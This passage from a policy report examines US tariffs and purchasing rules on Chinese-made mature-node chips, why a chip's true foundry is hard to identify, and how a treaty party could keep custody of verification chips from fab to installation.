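Suppliers used Chinese-owned foundries mainly because of cost, which they cited for 54% of the products made there. Where they could compare prices, 72% of the wafers were cheaper at the Chinese-owned foundry than at an alternative outside China, and the median Chinese price was 10% lower. These figures probably overstate the general price difference, because they cover only wafers that companies had already chosen to make in China.

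A discount of that size can determine where a maker of cheap power chips places its orders, but it should matter little to a treaty party. SMIC might charge roughly $18 million for the doubled order of small chips, and a foundry elsewhere would charge about $2 million more.

Suppliers also had reasons other than price for using Chinese foundries. SMIC and Hua Hong made 78% of the chips that respondents had produced at Chinese-owned foundries. Respondents said no other foundry was available for 31% of these chips, and they used a second foundry for another 41%. One supplier planned to expand in China because "no other region is growing mature node capacity like China", and several used Chinese foundries mainly to serve Chinese customers. Only 32% of the suppliers expected to increase their use of Chinese-owned foundries by 2032, while 77% expected to increase their use of foundries worldwide.

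### The Section 301 investigation

On 23 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into China's chip policies. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. USTR (2024) said the investigation would focus at first on mature-node chips, including those in cars, medical devices and weapons, and on silicon carbide wafers, which are used to make power chips.

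China declined to hold consultations. USTR received 26 written comments and held a public hearing on 11 March 2025, after the Trump administration had taken over the case. USTR issued its decision exactly a year after opening the investigation. The *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China had targeted the chip industry "for dominance" and that this targeting was unreasonable and burdened American commerce.

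The finding relies heavily on China's planning documents. USTR counted more than 100 national and local plans for the chip industry over 25 years, containing over 300 qualitative targets and 170 numerical ones. The most recent published market-share targets were 80% of sales in China and 56% of sales abroad. USTR argued that Chinese companies had little freedom to ignore such plans and could reach the targets only by displacing foreign firms. USTR also accused China of using other countries' dependence on it as a weapon, citing China's export limits on gallium, germanium and antimony.

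USTR's notice is better evidence of China's aims than of harm already done. It lists lost sales and weak investment among the harms to American companies but doesn't quantify either. A year earlier, the Commerce survey had found that Chinese-made chips were a very small share of the chips in American products. However, several suppliers in that survey complained that subsidised Chinese competitors were already pushing prices down, and USTR's case would be much stronger if fabs outside China began to close as a result. That possibility is part of the wider dispute over whether China is building too much capacity.

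USTR then set an additional tariff of 0%. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027, and USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days beforehand, by 24 May. This tariff is added to a 50% tariff on Chinese semiconductors that resulted from an earlier case about forced technology transfer. Diamond, a trade adviser at the law firm Thompson Hine, counts 18 categories of goods covered by the new action. They include pure silicon, wafers, diodes and transistors as well as complete chips.

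The Congressional Research Service says the administration proposed the initial zero rate while it sought a trade deal with China. Setting a date for a tariff but no rate gives American negotiators something to offer, but makes it hard for a company choosing a foundry to plan.

Although the investigation covered Chinese chips inside finished products, the tariff applies only to chips imported on their own. It would not apply to a Chinese-made microcontroller inside a washing machine from Mexico. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a tariff on embedded Chinese chips. To collect it, customs officials would have to know which fab made each chip in the washing machine, and judging by the survey, even the manufacturer often wouldn't know.

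### China's counter-measures

China's foreign ministry objected to the Section 301 finding, but the tariff was zero, so Beijing had little to retaliate against. China's main countermeasures came earlier, in response to other US actions.

In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In April 2025 it had also begun requiring licences for exports of several rare-earth materials. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

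China's closest equivalent to the Section 301 case was an anti-dumping investigation that its commerce ministry opened in September 2025. It covered American analog chips made at 40 nm and older, which Chinese firms accused companies such as Texas Instruments of selling too cheaply. By then, each government was accusing the other's mature-node chipmakers of unfair pricing. The White House said in November 2025 that China had agreed to end its investigation under the truce.

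The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS, quoted by Ganglani, thinks negotiators may work up to the deadline and says the dispute has moved from tariffs towards export controls. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction".

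In October 2026, USTR continued the tariffs from Trump's first term on about $50 billion of Chinese goods, according to Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*.

USTR's proposed new tariff on China exempts semiconductors because another law already covers them, as 안 (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The tariff would be 20% and could start as early as January, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). The proposal follows USTR's (2026) finding in November that 14 economies, including China, had excess manufacturing capacity.

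### Section 232 and mature nodes

That other law is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 inquiry into chips in April 2025. It covered imports from every country and explicitly included mature-node chips and bare wafers.

The tariff that followed in January 2026 barely affects mature-node chips. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the 25% rate applies only to logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, so that it covers AI accelerators but not laptops. Seven exceptions narrow it further, including one for American data centres. A report that would help decide the future of that exception was due on 1 July, but the Commerce Department had not published it by late August.

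Chinese mature-node chips therefore appear to fall outside both the excess-capacity tariff and the Section 232 tariff in force. The first would exclude them because Section 232 covers semiconductors, and the second is limited to far more advanced chips.

A second phase could change this. In January the White House announced that broader chip tariffs might follow trade talks, with reductions for companies that invest in American production, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a "targeted" policy was coming and that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariff, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He gave no rate or date. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts doubted tariffs alone would move much production.

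If the policy works as Lutnick described, it will reward Samsung for a fab in Texas as readily as it rewards Texas Instruments. Like the CHIPS Act, it would help the United States meet the location test but do little to help it meet the ownership test.

| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 301, technology transfer | Chips from China | 50% |
| Section 301, chip industry | Chips, wafers and silicon from China | 0% until 23 June 2027 |
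| Section 301, excess capacity | Other Chinese goods; semiconductors exempt | 20% proposed |
| Section 232 | Some advanced logic chips from any country | 25%, with exceptions |
| Section 5949 | Federal purchases containing chips from three Chinese companies | Due to start on 23 December 2027 |

### The federal purchasing ban

Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products or services that contain chips from SMIC or from two Chinese memory makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed detailed regulations on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

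The proposal applies even to very small purchases and off-the-shelf products, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*, though it does not generally forbid contractors from using the prohibited chips in their own operations. Agencies may keep and repair equipment they acquired before the ban starts, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). So older Chinese-made chips could remain in government systems for many years.

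Hua Hong is not on the list, although American suppliers used it and SMIC more than any other Chinese foundries. The government can add companies later, according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table*. The government has been inconsistent about which Chinese chipmakers it considers dangerous. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon published a new list of Chinese military companies that omitted YMTC and CXMT, then withdrew it within hours without explanation (DLA Piper, 2026).

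The ban depends on who designed, made or supplied the chip, so it covers an American-designed chip made in an SMIC fab. To comply, a contractor has to find out which foundry made each part, and the survey's respondents did worst at this. They could name the foundry for only 23% of the defence products that they knew or expected to contain Chinese-made chips. Most of the products they sold for defence use probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry.

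The law lets contractors rely, within reason, on their suppliers' certificates without commissioning an independent audit. That may be the only practical rule for a government that buys everything from laptops to fighter aircraft. A treaty party that bought its verification chips through ordinary channels would rely on the same kind of certificate, and a hostile government could arrange for a false one.

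### Why a chip does not show who made it

Respondents told BIS that a company could take its product apart, identify the designer of every chip and still not know who had made each one. There were frequently "no apparent physical characteristics" to show which company had fabricated a chip, or where. The marking on the package usually gives the brand and part number, and sometimes the country where the chip was packaged.

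A chip's brand is a particularly poor guide to who made it. American or European companies designed nearly all the chips in the survey that came from Chinese-owned foundries, so a buyer who avoided Chinese brands would have excluded almost none of them. Such a buyer would also have ruled out some chips that Chinese-owned foundries didn't make, such as Gowin's FPGAs made by TSMC.

Part numbers don't reliably show where a chip was made either. If a supplier uses both a Chinese foundry and one elsewhere for the same chip, two parts with identical markings can come from different countries. Some suppliers disclose the origin. Texas Instruments, for example, prints codes for the countries of fabrication and packaging on its shipping labels. But the label is on the box, so it is easily lost when a distributor repacks the chips, and many of the defence suppliers bought through distributors.

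One company in the survey described three further obstacles. Its suppliers could refuse to share component details they considered trade secrets, its own databases had no field for a chip's process node, and distributors were often the official buyers. These obstacles can keep information about a chip from reaching the company that uses it, even when no one is dishonest.

Customs papers can also be misleading, because countries define origin differently. US customs has generally treated the country where a chip was packaged as its origin. In April 2025, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers that Chinese customs would instead use the country where the wafer was fabricated. A chip made by SMIC and packaged in Malaysia could therefore be classified as Malaysian by US customs and as Chinese by Chinese customs.

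A laboratory can learn more about a chip's origin than a buyer can. Each foundry builds its transistors and wiring slightly differently, and specialists can often recognise a process by cutting through a chip and examining the layers under an electron microscope. In 2023 TechInsights used methods like these to identify SMIC as the maker of the processor in a new Huawei phone. But the examination destroys the chip, so an inspector could use it only on samples. It would also identify only the process and would not show whether anyone had altered the design.

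### Keeping custody from the fab onwards

A treaty party can therefore know where its chips came from only by tracking them continuously. This requires a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each wafer and chip, backed by guards and seals. A home fab is the natural place to start that record, but its value is lost if the chips then pass through a foreign packaging plant or an ordinary distributor.

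| Stage | Main danger | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Design files and masks | Someone alters the layout | A domestic mask shop, and a comparison of the masks with the approved files |
| Fabrication | Someone swaps wafers or makes extra ones | Numbered wafers, counted in and out, with every scrapped one accounted for |
| Packaging and testing | A copy replaces a genuine chip, or a secret key leaks | A guarded line on home soil |
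| Storage and transport | Someone substitutes chips on the way | Sealed containers and escorts |
| Installation abroad | The host tampers with the device | Identity checks on arrival and a tamper-evident enclosure |

The Pentagon's accreditation scheme already covers most of the first three stages for American weapons. The quantities are also manageable. Fabs usually move wafers in carriers of 25, so the doubled order for ten million small chips would fill 720 carriers over a year, or about two a day. The ten thousand comparison devices for auditing rooms would come from a single carrier, which one team could follow from start to finish.

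Engineers could make the later stages easier by giving each chip an identity that is hard to copy. One method is a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response to a signal depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The party would record each chip's responses at its own packaging plant and check them again when the chip arrives. A substitute should fail this test. But the test shows only that the chip is the same one measured at the plant, so it would miss a chip replaced before that first measurement.

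Stock parts are still usable if the buyer can trace them through the supply chain. A government could ask a domestic company for wafer records from a particular fab, collect the chips at the factory instead of buying them through the usual sales channels, and have its own staff watch the packaging. The company would need to agree before production began, because it can't recover records it never kept.

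Custody of a verification device is hardest to maintain at the end, because the device has to sit in the Prover's data centre. The Prover will also want to examine the device before letting it in, and every examination gives the Prover a chance to tamper with it. The Verifier could deliver more devices than it needs and let the Prover choose at random which to install and which to take apart. The Prover would then get samples that the Verifier could not have picked, and the Verifier would never have to install a device that the Prover had opened.
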